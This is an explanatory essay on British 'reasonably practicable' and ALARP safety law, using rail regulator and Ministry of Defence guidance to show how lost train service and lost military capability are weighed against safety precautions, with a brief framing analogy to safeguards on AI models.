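# Lost military capability and lost train service as costs of safety, and what they imply for AI

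## What does "reasonably practicable" require, and where does lost function enter?

British law requires organisations to protect people from the dangers of their work "so far as is reasonably practicable". This standard is central to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the country's main safety statute, and to many safety regulations. An employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

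The sacrifice is usually money, but some precautions also take away part of what the activity is for. An air force that grounds an aircraft until engineers fix a fault loses the missions it would have flown, and a railway that slows its trains past a hazard loses speed and perhaps passengers. Developers of AI models face a comparable loss. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as refusals, filters, restricted access or a delayed release, and each can leave people with a model that does less or reaches them later. Defence and the railway both have rules for counting lost function, and both sets of rules start from a test that the Court of Appeal laid down after a death in a coal mine.

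### The test from Edwards

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage that miners use to move about). The duty was absolute, but an owner was not liable if he proved that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the side of a road had given way because of a hidden defect and killed a timberman. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice organisation, more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, but the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this one too. The Board lost because it had to prove that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable, and nobody on its side had considered the question.

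The court's wording has been the starting point ever since, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, quotes it to new inspectors in its *ALARP "at a glance"*. "Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice that the precaution involves, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

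So the comparison is weighted towards safety from the start. HSE explains that the legal default is to take the precaution, and anyone who wants to leave it out must justify doing so. It gives two deliberately extreme examples: spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. There is also a practical argument for this weighting, because the mine owner keeps the money saved by leaving out a prop, while the timberman bears the risk of falling rock.

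A little notation shows how far this departs from ordinary economic appraisal. Let *B* be the safety benefit of a measure in money and *C* the sacrifice. An ordinary appraisal recommends the measure if *B* is greater than *C*. Under the Edwards test the measure must go in unless

*C* > *D* × *B*

where *D* is the disproportion factor, the multiple of the safety benefit that the sacrifice must exceed before anyone may refuse the precaution. *D* is always more than 1, and HSE allows it to rise with the size of the initial risk, though the courts have never fixed a number for it.

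### Good practice comes before arithmetic

Inspectors usually describe a risk as ALARP when it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The 1974 Act and most regulations say "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists shorten to SFAIRP. HSE treats the two as the same test, but formal legal documents must use the statute's exact words. The duty holder is the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk. This was the Coal Board in Edwards and is most often an employer today.

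*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations that HSE has since withdrawn, divides risks, from highest to lowest, into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. People live with tolerable risks for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody controls them properly and keeps them under review. A risk in this middle band is tolerable only if it is also ALARP.

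Most duty holders never carry out the computation in Edwards. In the great majority of cases, HSE decides by looking at good practice, meaning the standards it has judged to satisfy the law when properly applied to a relevant case. Setting such a standard already involved weighing cost against risk, so each firm need not do it again. A firm that prefers another method must show that it works at least as well. If a few cautious companies adopt a stricter standard, that alone does not oblige their competitors to follow, and an old plant need not always match a new one.

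Where good practice doesn't fully cover a risk, as may happen with a new technology, the duty holder follows whatever practice there is and then considers what more it could do. It can often decide by common sense, adopting a cheap fix for a serious danger and rejecting a very expensive one that would bring only a marginal gain. Formal cost-benefit analysis (CBA), which compares costs and benefits in money as far as possible, is for the remaining hard cases, mostly in high-hazard industries or with new technology.

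Two rules in the withdrawn HSE note affect how a duty holder counts a measure's costs and benefits. The duty holder subtracts any savings the measure brings, such as less damage to plant, from its cost before comparing the two. This is called netting off. And if the measure transfers risk from one group of people to another, the added risk reduces the benefit. In HSE's example, a site replaces a bulk tank of a hazardous substance with drums. The neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums are less safe, and the duty holder has to count the workers' added risk as far as it controls it.

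### The rail regulator's worked example

ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), which the rail regulator wrote for its own staff, contains a complete calculation for an unnamed safety scheme. The scheme costs £5m at 2010 prices, lasts ten years, and each year prevents the equivalent of 0.6 of a statistical fatality. ORR counts a major injury as a tenth of a death and a reportable minor injury as a two-hundredth, so preventing six major injuries a year would also count as 0.6.

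ORR converts this into money using the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the sum that British appraisal attaches to a risk reduction expected to prevent one death. It is not the price of any particular person's life. If a measure lowers the annual chance of death by one in a million for each of a million people, it should prevent one death a year, though nobody will know whose. In the example the VPF is £1.636m. About two-thirds of that covers what the official tables call human costs, and nearly all the rest covers lost economic output.

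The benefit is then 0.6 × £1.636m, or about £0.98m a year. Benefits are based on what people would pay, and people pay prices that include tax, so ORR multiplies the £5m cost by 1.19 to make the two comparable, which gives £5.95m. It spreads that sum evenly over the ten years, at £0.595m a year, and adds a financing charge of 6% on the outstanding balance. The charge is £0.357m in the first year and falls to less than £0.04m in the last.

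Finally ORR discounts both streams, since money later is worth less than money now. Costs shrink by 3.5% a year. Benefits shrink by only 1.5%, because the VPF itself rises by about 2% a year as incomes grow. A selection of the yearly figures, in millions of pounds, looks like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment and financing | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.63 | |
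| Discounted cost | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 6.67 |
| Benefit | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | |
| Discounted benefit | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 9.04 |

Benefits are 1.36 times costs, so ORR would expect the scheme to be reasonably practicable. This conclusion doesn't depend on a disproportion factor, because the scheme would pass an ordinary appraisal.

The tilt towards safety matters once the cost exceeds the benefit, which can happen when lost function is counted. ORR counts as a cost any revenue the duty holder continues to lose because of the measure, "for example if trains are slowed down". Suppose the same scheme also slowed trains enough to lose the company £0.4m a year in fares. Discounted at 3.5%, that adds about £3.3m over ten years and brings the total cost to roughly £10m, against a benefit of £9.04m. An ordinary appraisal would now reject the scheme, but ORR's guidance requires the company to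 exercise professional judgement, and a cost about a tenth above the benefit would be hard to describe as grossly disproportionate. ORR also tells its staff that a CBA can never decide the matter alone and should not be the sole justification for removing an existing precaution.

### Five miles an hour

HSE acknowledges that some risk remains however much a duty holder spends, unless the activity stops altogether. Judges had already met this problem in the law of negligence, the judge-made rules under which an injured person claims damages from someone who failed to take reasonable care.

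*Daborn v Bath Tramways Motor Co Ltd* (1946) concerned a wartime road accident. According to Case Judgments' online summary, the claimant was driving a left-hand-drive ambulance with a completely closed rear, so she could see nothing immediately behind her. A large notice on the back warned other drivers that the vehicle was left-hand drive and gave no signals. She put out her left hand to indicate a right turn and began to turn just as a bus was trying to pass. The bus hit the ambulance, which overturned, seriously injuring her. The bus company argued that she was partly to blame because she had not checked for traffic behind. The court disagreed because the country was at war, important work had to go on, and no other vehicles were available for it.

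Lord Justice Asquith gave the reason in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in full eight years later in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954). What counts as reasonable care depends partly on how important the purpose is. Asquith's example was a limit of five miles an hour on every train in the country, which would prevent some accidents but leave national life "intolerably slowed down". He concluded that a sufficiently important purpose "justifies the assumption of abnormal risk".

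Asquith used an absurd speed limit, which nobody in the case had proposed, to show that everybody already accepts some deaths in exchange for speed. His remark doesn't specify how many deaths are acceptable for a given gain in speed, so it would be little help to a judge deciding between 60 and 80 miles an hour.

*Watt* was a harder test of the same idea because the injured person was an employee suing his employer. On 27 July 1951 the fire station at Watford received a call that a woman was trapped under a heavy vehicle 200 or 300 yards away. The station had a lifting jack on loan, weighing between two and three hundredweight (100 to 150 kilograms), but the only lorry fitted to carry it was out on other work. The officer in charge had the jack loaded onto a flat lorry with nothing to tie it to, and three firemen rode in the back with it. When the driver braked suddenly, the jack slid and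 crushed the leg of one of them, William Watt.

Watt's lawyer argued that the council should have kept a properly fitted lorry available, or else left the jack behind and telephoned the fire station at St Albans, seven miles away, which would have taken about ten minutes longer. All three judges rejected the argument. Lord Justice Singleton doubted that any reasonably careful officer would have acted differently. Lord Justice Morris noted that the jack was rarely called for, and thought that a station of that size could not be expected to keep a second fitted vehicle. Watt, a fireman since 1939, knew of only one earlier call for it.

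The law already balanced a risk against the measures needed to remove it. Lord Justice Denning added that "one must balance the risk against the end to be achieved." He also limited this principle. Watt would without doubt have won, he said, if the accident had happened in a commercial business with no emergency, because making a profit is a very different end from saving life or limb. Even in a rescue, he said, fire engines should not run red lights, because the danger is too great.

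Lost function plainly counted in *Watt*. The safer course would have delayed a rescue by ten minutes, and the court refused to require it. But the function was saving life, so the case is weak support for weighing convenience, punctuality or profit against an injury.

### Why the negligence cases do not settle the statutory test

The statutory question is narrower than Denning's. In negligence a court can consider how useful the whole activity is, but under the statutory test the duty holder must show what a particular precaution would sacrifice. A railway may be worth billions of pounds a year to the country, but if a precaution delays each train by one minute, the sacrifice is that minute and whatever else the precaution requires. The value of the rest of the service is irrelevant because the precaution doesn't remove it.

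The jack is a smaller example of the same thing. Waiting for St Albans would have delayed the rescue. Bolting a few anchor points to the flat lorry months earlier would have cost some money but delayed nobody, so under the statutory test the importance of the rescue would not excuse leaving them off. Whether the council should have paid for them would depend on the price and on how often the jack was needed.

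The burden of proof also differs. An employee who sues in negligence must prove that the employer failed to take reasonable steps. Under a statutory duty like the one in Edwards, the employer must prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable, and breach of the duty may also be a crime.

The difference in substance between the two standards is less certain than regulators' guidance suggests. The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), about a knitting-factory worker who lost some of her hearing after years of noise between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of practice at the time set the limit at 90. The justices decided by three to two that employers of average knowledge could rely on the code until the late 1980s, and that the Factories Act 1961 duty to keep a workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable"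 was no stricter than negligence in this respect.

Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment in the UK Supreme Court, went further. He thought the considerations relevant to reasonable practicability must very largely match those in negligence, though he accepted that the point did not strictly arise. The Court of Appeal had said that an employer must show at least a "substantial disproportion" before leaving a precaution out. Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on a duty to do only what is reasonably practicable. The regulators, ORR and HSE, have nevertheless kept gross disproportion in guidance that they issued or updated after the judgment. A duty holder dealing with an inspector should therefore expect the balance to be weighted towards safety, while one defending a claim in court can at least argue that Parliament never required that weighting.

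Lord Mance also drew on *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), another case about a fatal mine roof fall, in which the House of Lords took a broad view of what may count against a precaution. Lord Reid held that a practicable precaution must be taken unless that would be unreasonable "in the whole circumstances". Besides trouble and expense, he considered that the danger was very rare, and that props would have given only partial protection and might have created a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that an employer's liability could be settled merely by comparing the risk with the sacrifice in money, time or trouble.

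On that reading, a court could consider lost function even though the Edwards formula does not name it. The judges in these statutory cases did not have to, because the cases concerned roof supports and ear protectors, which take money and trouble but leave a mine or factory running. The bodies that regulate or run each activity have done the detailed counting. ORR counts the effect of slower trains as lost revenue, and UK defence guidance explicitly adds capability to the list of sacrifices.

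## How does UK defence guidance count lost military capability?

Military capability is the ability of the armed forces to carry out a task, and a safety measure may restrict, delay or remove it. A ban on night flying, for example, restricts capability. The Ministry of Defence has accepted since at least 2007 that such a loss can weigh against a safety measure, but it has been inconsistent about where in the decision to count it. Some of its documents count lost capability, along with money, as part of the sacrifice a safety measure requires. Under its rule for military aircraft, the benefit of flying is considered after the duty holder has decided which precautions to take.

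### The changing definition in Defence Standard 00-56

Defence Standard 00-56 contains the safety requirements that the Ministry of Defence writes into contracts with the companies that design, build and support its equipment. Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), has the plainest wording on capability. A risk was ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) once someone had demonstrated that the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That cost included "the loss of defence capability" as well as money and other resources.

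This splits the sacrifice *C* in the Edwards test into two parts. Let *M* be the money, time and trouble that a precaution takes, and *K* the capability it takes away. The duty holder may refuse the precaution if

*M* + *K* > *D* × *B*

where *B* is still the safety benefit and *D* the disproportion factor. Counting *K* usually makes refusal easier. It can also work the other way, since a more reliable engine may be safer and also keep the aircraft out of the workshop, in which case *K* is negative. The definition doesn't include a way of measuring *K*, and a project team that could choose any figure it liked could refuse almost any precaution.

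Six years later, the ministry's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), added capability to the traditional list. Its guidance leaflet, *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), describes the sacrifice as "money, time, trouble and capability". But DE&S was not consistent even within the leaflet. One paragraph earlier, and again when it explains gross disproportion, it lists only money, time and trouble. Further on, it treats the effects of withdrawing equipment from service as part of "time and trouble", so on its reading the traditional list could already include lost capability. DE&S also thought that capability, unlike money alone, could support the continued use of equipment, under strict conditions, before its permanent fix is in place.

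The ministry's project teams follow a procedure called SMP07 to decide whether a risk is ALARP. The version in the Ministry of Defence's *SMP07* (2007) quoted the Issue 4 definition and added that cost includes "penalties to military capability". Slides from the Ministry of Defence (2019) still gave the same definition, just below a description of the sacrifice as money, time or trouble.

By July 2021 the definition had changed. Version 4.1 of the Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021) takes its definition from HSE, in which an organisation weighs a risk against "the trouble, time and money needed to control it". It even keeps HSE's reference to the level to which "we expect to see workplace risks controlled", where "we" originally meant the regulator. The old sentence about penalties to military capability still appears a few pages later, but a team that reads only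 the definition will miss it and leave capability out of the calculation.

The current standard, Issue 8 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also uses the HSE wording, and its definition of ALARP does not mention capability. The change must have come in an earlier issue, because in 2021 SMP07 already quoted the new definition from the standard.

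Issue 8 gives no reason for this. It may be because the standard is for contractors, and under Issue 8 only the Ministry of Defence's accountable person can judge whether a risk is ALARP and tolerable. A manufacturer can estimate the cost of a redesign, but it can't judge how a month without a radar would affect a ship's crew. That can't be the whole explanation, since Issue 4 was also for contractors. Issue 8 refers readers elsewhere for guidance on ALARP in a military context.

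Other current documents differ on whether they include lost capability. The Ministry of Defence's department-wide policy, *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024), has the employer weigh a risk against trouble, time and money. The ministry's code for munitions and explosives, *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 105 Safety Risk Management* (2026), still uses the definition that includes "the loss of defence capability" and attributes it to Defence Standard 00-056, which no longer contains it.

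This probably has little legal effect, because on Lord Reid's broad view a court could consider lost capability whichever list the ministry used. It could affect a project team more, because the team works from the procedure it is given and may never go to court.

### The rule for military aircraft

Military flying has its own rule on risks to life, the Ministry of Defence's *RA 1210*. Issue 9 of the rule requires an aviation duty holder, who is personally accountable for the risk from the aircraft in their area, to answer two questions in a fixed order.

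The duty holder first assesses whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by comparing the sacrifice each further precaution would require "in time, money or trouble" with the reduction in risk it would bring. As usual, this comparison is weighted towards safety. Only once the risk is ALARP, the duty holder decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable by comparing it with the expected benefit of the flying. The exposure must be in proportion to that benefit.

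The operational need matters at this later stage. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a risk that is tolerable for an urgent operation but not for a less urgent one, and cites HSE's view that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. The ministry also accepts, in guidance for procurement staff, that higher risks may be tolerable in wartime.

The publication history of the Ministry of Defence's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210* (2026) shows that Issue 10 has since replaced Issue 9, dated 30 September 2025, on 4 June 2026. In its *Notice of Authorized Amendment*, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates military flying, described the revision as minor. The MAA had found that two overlapping terms, "Defence Aviation" and "Defence Air Environment", left some organisations unsure whether its rules covered them. It dropped the first term and redefined the second, and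 the notice lists no change to the rules on ALARP or tolerability.

If the split in RA 1210 is read literally, so that lost flying never counts as a sacrifice, grounding an aircraft would always be reasonably practicable, because it costs little and may even save money on fuel. No military aircraft could then take off, since every flight carries some risk. The ministry obviously doesn't intend this. A duty holder must either treat some lost flying as "trouble", as DE&S did, or treat grounding as giving up the activity, which falls under the tolerability question. RA 1210's annex on ALARP doesn't settle which. The choice matters most for partial restrictions such as a night-flying ban, which look like ordinary precautions but remove some of the aircraft's capability.

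### Does the same mission count twice?

A duty holder who counts capability as a sacrifice in the ALARP test and again as a benefit in the tolerability judgement may seem to use the same missions to justify the risk twice. An example with invented figures helps show when counting capability in both places is a mistake.

Suppose a fleet of transport helicopters has a cockpit display that sometimes freezes. The flying is worth £40m a year to the ministry. The fault causes expected harm, in deaths and injuries, of £2m a year, half of it at night. A ban on night flying would prevent £1m of harm a year and cost £0.1m in new schedules and training. With a disproportion factor of 5, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, the duty holder may refuse the ban if the sacrifice is more than £5m a year. The table shows the sacrifice under three ways of counting, for two values of the night flying.

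| What the duty holder counts | Night flying worth £3m | Night flying worth £15m |
|---|---|---|
| Money, time and trouble, with capability left out | £0.1m: must ban | £0.1m: must ban |
| Lost capability as well, once | £3.1m: must ban | £15.1m: may fly |
| Lost capability as well, twice | £6.1m: may fly | £30.1m: may fly |

The tolerability judgement comes next. If the night flying is worth £3m and the duty holder counts it once, night flying is banned, leaving £37m of benefit against £1m of harm. If it is worth £15m, night flying continues, with £40m of benefit against £2m of harm. The value of the night missions appears in both tests, but the two appearances are not added together, because the risk has to pass each test separately. ALARP compares the night flying with the harm that a ban would prevent, while tolerability compares all the flying that goes ahead with all the harm that remains.

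The order also matters because a duty holder who went straight to tolerability would weigh £40m of benefit against £2m of harm and keep flying at night in both cases, even though a ban is required when the night flying is worth only £3m.

So using capability in both tests is not double counting in itself. The worry still has some basis, because an urgent mission makes it easier to refuse a precaution and then to tolerate the remaining risk. As written, RA 1210 avoids this by keeping operational benefit out of the ALARP test. But if "trouble" excludes lost flying, the duty holder must give up £15m of night missions to prevent £1m of harm, which is well beyond a factor of 5.

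One sentence in SMP07 can lead to real double counting within the ALARP test itself. When project teams decide how far to reduce a risk, the Ministry of Defence tells them to consider both what the forces gain by accepting it and what any further reduction would cost. For the helicopters, the benefit of accepting the night risk is the night missions, and the cost of removing that risk is mostly the loss of the same missions. A team that counts both gets the result in the bottom row of the table, and when night flying is worth £3m, the team wrongly avoids the ban.

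A less obvious error is to count lost capability twice when it would itself have protected people. The DE&S leaflet gives the example of equipment that provides an essential layer of defence, so withdrawing it could increase the overall risk. This is risk transfer, as with HSE's chemical drums, so the added danger reduces the safety benefit of the measure. Suppose that £0.4m of the £3m of night flying is the value of lives saved by evacuating casualties. The ban now prevents only £0.6m of harm overall, and the limit on the sacrifice falls from £5m to £3m. The duty holder must then take the same £0.4m out of the sacrifice, which leaves £2.7m, so the ban is still required. If the £0.4m were left in, the sacrifice would be £3.1m, just enough to justify refusing the ban.

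The result also depends heavily on how these lives are counted. Counting them as a sacrifice adds £0.4m to the case against the ban, while counting them as a reduction in the safety benefit lowers the limit by five times as much, or £2m. HSE's treatment is reasonable, since the death of a casualty waiting for a helicopter matters as much as the death of a pilot in a crash. But it gives anyone who wants to keep a capability a motive to describe lost missions as lost lives, so a reviewer should ask for evidence of those lost lives that is as strong as the evidence for the original hazard.

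### Budgets, the public and other limits

A team cannot use a shortage of money as an excuse under any of these rules. The Ministry of Defence states in SMP07 that a team must not use the limits of its project budget to justify accepting a risk as ALARP, and that affordability is not a legitimate factor in considering costs. The team can consider the price of a measure, but not whether its project can afford it. A team could try to get around this by describing the budget problem as a loss of capability. If a £20m repair would use up the money for two new helicopters, the team might count both the £20m and the two lost helicopters as costs. That is double counting again, because the helicopters are what the £20m would otherwise have bought.

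The team may consider how long the equipment will remain in use. An expensive modification to an aircraft that retires next year provides only one year of extra safety. If the ministry later extends the aircraft's life, the modification may become reasonably practicable, and the team has to reconsider it.

In SMP07, however, the Ministry of Defence suggests using a VPF of about £1m with a suitably pessimistic estimate of the number of deaths. It says that no authoritative guidance on the value exists, but notes elsewhere in the procedure that the Department for Transport publishes VPF figures every year. ORR used £1.636m at 2010 prices in its worked example. Using £1m instead would reduce the calculated value of each prevented death by nearly two-fifths, making every precaution easier to refuse unless the pessimistic estimate of deaths made up the difference.

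Capability also counts for less once a risk is above the tolerable range. Issue 8 of the standard requires contractors and project teams to reduce an intolerable risk irrespective of cost. SMP07 is a little less strict, and allows such a risk if it is already ALARP and there are exceptional reasons for the activity. If the risk is still too high after a team has taken every reasonably practicable measure, the Ministry of Defence suggests that the team may have to redesign part of the system or change the capability requirement.

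The Ministry of Defence is stricter about risks to the public than about risks to its trained personnel. SMP07 allows a project to set one standard for people who work directly with a system, a stricter one for other employees who come into contact with it, and the strictest for the general public. A possible reason appears in the munitions code, where the ministry lists factors that may affect a decision. One is whether people understand the risk and accept it as part of their duty, or have it imposed on them by someone else.

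RA 1210 classes an accident as "catastrophic" if it could kill three or more Ministry of Defence employees engaged in the activity, or a single member of the public. An accident that could kill only one or two of those employees is "critical". If a hazard is likely to kill one crew member about once a year, the ministry classes the risk as high and assigns it to an operating duty holder. The risk is very high if the person killed would be a passer-by, and it then belongs to a senior duty holder, the top level of the chain. The classification determines who is accountable for the risk, not whether the risk is ALARP or tolerable.

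SMP07 also warns that when a system fails to meet its tolerability criteria, a team will be tempted to change the criteria first. The Ministry of Defence tells teams to resist this, particularly where there is a feasible way to reduce the risk. The temptation arises because the ministry both wants the capability and decides how much risk to accept for it. In an archived procedure on safety requirements, the ministry states that only it can decide how much risk to tolerate for the military benefit. RA 1210 warns duty holders that, after an accident, only the courts can decide definitively whether the argument was valid.

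### The United States and Australia

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, instead seeks acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost. It has no equivalent of gross disproportion. Suppose a shield around a fuel tank would reduce a helicopter's range from 500 miles to 450. Under the capability definition in Issue 4, the 50 lost miles are a sacrifice, and the team weighs them against the lives the shield would save, giving extra weight to safety. Under MIL-STD-882E, if the 500-mile requirement is a constraint, on a strict reading the designers must look for a safety measure that fits within it. Programme managers can change the requirement, but the standard doesn't give safety the same extra weight in that decision.

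British contractors can't avoid the British test by using the American standard, MIL-STD-882E. Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) includes an annex on adopting that standard, but under Part 1 a contractor who uses another standard has to show that it is equivalent and make up any shortfall.

Australia's approach is much closer to Britain's. Its work health and safety law puts the gross disproportion test in statute, whereas British regulators rely on case law that Lord Mance questioned. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), which regulates Australian military flying, explains how to apply the law in *Chapter 14 Annex A*. Risk assessors first establish why the activity matters, how urgent it is and what it contributes to capability, and DASA says this significance bears directly on what is reasonably practicable. Once all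 reasonably practicable controls are in place, a person with enough authority for the remaining risk decides whether to proceed, and may retain a higher risk if the benefits outweigh the possible harm.

Australian guidance therefore counts the value of the activity in both places. An assessor might wrongly use the significance of the whole activity to reject a control that would affect only a small part of it. DASA's example of a passenger aircraft with a broken seat restraint shows how to avoid this. Cancelling all the aircraft's flights until somebody mends the restraint would eliminate the risk, but would lose the whole benefit of those flights. Removing the seat would also eliminate the risk, provided that this creates no new danger, and would lose only one passenger's place.

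## When may the armed forces keep using equipment whose risk has not been fixed?

Engineers may need years to design, test and fit a permanent repair to a helicopter or a tank. Until then the armed forces can withdraw the equipment, restrict its use, or keep using it as before and accept more risk than after the repair. The main British guidance on this choice is the 2013 leaflet in which DE&S added capability to the list of sacrifices.

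The leaflet still appears to be in force. It is on the Ministry of Defence's list of current leaflets, *Safety and Environmental Protection Leaflets* (2024), in the version in effect from 19 December 2024. It isn't among the replaced leaflets listed in the ministry's *ASEMS Supporting Documentation*. But DE&S wrote it when the defence standard still counted lost capability as a cost, and later documents handle the argument differently.

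### Why capability can justify a delay when money cannot

DE&S says that nobody may operate equipment until someone has formally assessed its risks, justified them and declared them ALARP and tolerable. This rule covers trials and disposal as well as military operations. However, DE&S allows for an operational imperative, which is a closely defined military need to use the equipment before its permanent fix is in place. In that case, a duty holder may be able to make a credible case that the risk is already ALARP and tolerable, so that essential capability is maintained. This would not be permissible if money were the only consideration.

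The armed forces may sometimes keep using equipment whose risk has not been fixed, mostly because fixes take time. If a replacement part is reasonably practicable, the ministry has to buy it and can no longer use the price as a reason not to. But if engineers are still designing the part, the ministry can't fit it yet, however much it spends. Until the part is ready, the ministry can either withdraw the aircraft or fly it with whatever temporary precautions are available. Withdrawal would mean losing the aircraft's capability until the part arrives. If that loss is grossly disproportionate to the harm that withdrawal would prevent, the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) for now. It stops being ALARP once the part is ready and nobody has fitted it.

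DE&S calls this argument unique to the military, which is probably too strong. In *Watt* the Court of Appeal accepted that a fire brigade could use an unsuitable lorry when the suitable one was out, and ORR lets a railway count fares lost because trains run slower as a cost. The military argument differs more in how much risk it can justify. DE&S's *Equipment Safety and Environmental Protection (SEP) Risk Referral* (2024), a companion leaflet on who decides, accepts that operations may, in exceptional cases, expose people to risks that would be abnormal in civilian work.

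### The decision tree

The 2013 leaflet ends with a flow chart for new hazards and for periodic reviews of old ones. The duty holder and the project team first assess the risk and look for precautions, starting with design changes, then procedures and restrictions. Next, they answer up to three questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk ALARP and tolerable now, without a capability restriction? | Declare it so, with an action and a due date if it needs more work to stay that way | Go to the next question |
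| Is it ALARP and tolerable now, with a capability restriction? | Declare it so, again with an action and a due date if needed | Go to the next question |
| Do exceptional circumstances prevail? | Declare it ALARP and tolerable while they last, then cease the activity | Do not undertake the activity |

For the invented helicopters whose cockpit display sometimes freezes, the duty holder first considers whether crews can fly by day and night. If a frozen display is too dangerous in the dark, the duty holder then considers flying by day only. If that makes the risk ALARP and tolerable, the fleet gives up its night missions until a new display is ready. The duty holder asks the third question only about an activity that fails the first two, such as evacuating wounded soldiers at night.

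DE&S therefore expects the armed forces to lose some capability before anyone considers an exception. A commander who needs equipment that is too dangerous for full use must first find out what it could still do under restrictions. The exception covers only the need that restricted use can't meet.

Under the leaflet, circumstances are exceptional when not carrying out an activity would endanger safety or national security more "than ceasing the activity" would. Not carrying out an activity is much the same as ceasing it, so DE&S presumably meant "than continuing it". On that reading, the night evacuation may go ahead if leaving the wounded where they are is more dangerous than flying.

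*JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), the Ministry of Defence's department-wide policy, gives actual or imminent combat and saving a life as examples of exceptional circumstances that might justify an unacceptable risk. A peacetime patrol meant to deter an attack might qualify under the leaflet, since it protects national security, but it isn't combat and may save nobody in particular. However, the policy also lets a very high-risk activity continue on "rare occasions" when it is essential to a military task, which the ministry calls an urgent operational imperative. The patrol could meet that description, so the current policy gives duty holders both a narrow exception and a broad one.

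The 2013 leaflet has a separate exception for commanders, who may operate outside the ALARP boundary "for very short periods" to meet an immediate operational imperative. DE&S doesn't define "very short".

### The conditions

A duty holder who wants to keep using equipment before its engineered fix is ready has to meet a series of conditions before declaring the risk ALARP:

- The ministry must have a fully costed programme under way to introduce the fix as soon as reasonably practicable.
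- The project team must investigate every interim measure and adopt those that are practicable.
- The decision must rest on a closely defined operational imperative and state what it excludes, such as non-operational use.
- If the imperative changes, the duty holder must revalidate the ALARP status.
- If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, someone at the appropriate level must endorse the decision to tolerate it.
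- The team must keep the interim measures under continual review, and analyse the risk again if it comes to doubt them.
- The team must record all the options in the hazard log and the safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use).

If the ministry misses the timetable for the fix, "in particular for financial reasons", the risk loses its ALARP status. The duty holder then no longer has the declaration that makes it permissible to operate the equipment.

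An imperative to fly supplies to troops under attack doesn't justify using the same aircraft for an air display. But if the duty holder defines the imperative as "supporting operations", it could cover almost everything the aircraft does, including much of the training.

### A slow fix and a quick one

DE&S gives the example of a system with an unacceptable risk. Eliminating the hazard isn't feasible because the operational benefits of keeping the system in service are too great. The project team has two other options, both reasonably practicable.

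Option 1 is an engineering modification that would make the risk broadly acceptable but would take a long time to design, test and implement. Option 2 is an interim control, which safety engineers rank lower because it is a less reliable kind of precaution, but the team can adopt it quickly and it reduces the risk to a tolerable level.

DE&S allows the system to stay in use with Option 2, provided the control makes the risk tolerable and the operating duty holder agrees to manage that risk. The team may declare the risk ALARP once the interim control is in place. The team must still implement Option 1 as soon as reasonably practicable, under an approved and fully funded plan, and must not abandon or delay it purely for financial reasons.

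In the helicopter example, Option 1 might be a new display and Option 2 a rule that a second crew member constantly checks the standby instruments. The rule depends on a tired person noticing a problem at night, so it can't simply replace the new display. The team also can't argue that the new display is unnecessary because the rule has made the risk tolerable. A tolerable risk must still be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the team has already found that the new display is reasonably practicable.

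A team may also discover a new precaution for equipment already in service. DE&S says this doesn't necessarily mean that the existing risk is no longer ALARP, only that the ministry must introduce the precaution as soon as is reasonably practicable. If every new precaution had that effect, the armed forces would have to take a fleet out of service whenever someone invented a better component.

### Who may accept the risk

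The people who buy and maintain equipment can't accept a serious risk on behalf of the people who use it. Under the 2024 leaflet, DE&S assesses the equipment, but a duty holder of the right seniority, normally in the armed forces, must decide whether to tolerate the remaining risk. Referral to a duty holder is mandatory for Class A risks, which DE&S considers intolerable unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity.

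The referral starts with the project's safety committee and goes through a senior DE&S safety official to the delivery duty holder, the lowest of three levels of duty holder in the armed forces. The operating duty holder and the senior duty holder are above. The project team fills in a form describing the hazard, the precautions it has taken, and those it has not taken and why. It also has to describe what the forces would lose by withdrawing or restricting the equipment. Each person in the chain can recommend withdrawal, look for money for a fix, change how the forces use the equipment, or pass the decision up.

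If the senior duty holder decides that the operational imperative justifies a very high risk, the form goes to a minister, who can note the decision or disagree with it. Both replies include a requirement to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. The form doesn't give a minister who disagrees a box for ordering the forces to stop, but presumably the forces would have to stop, because they would have lost their justification for carrying on.

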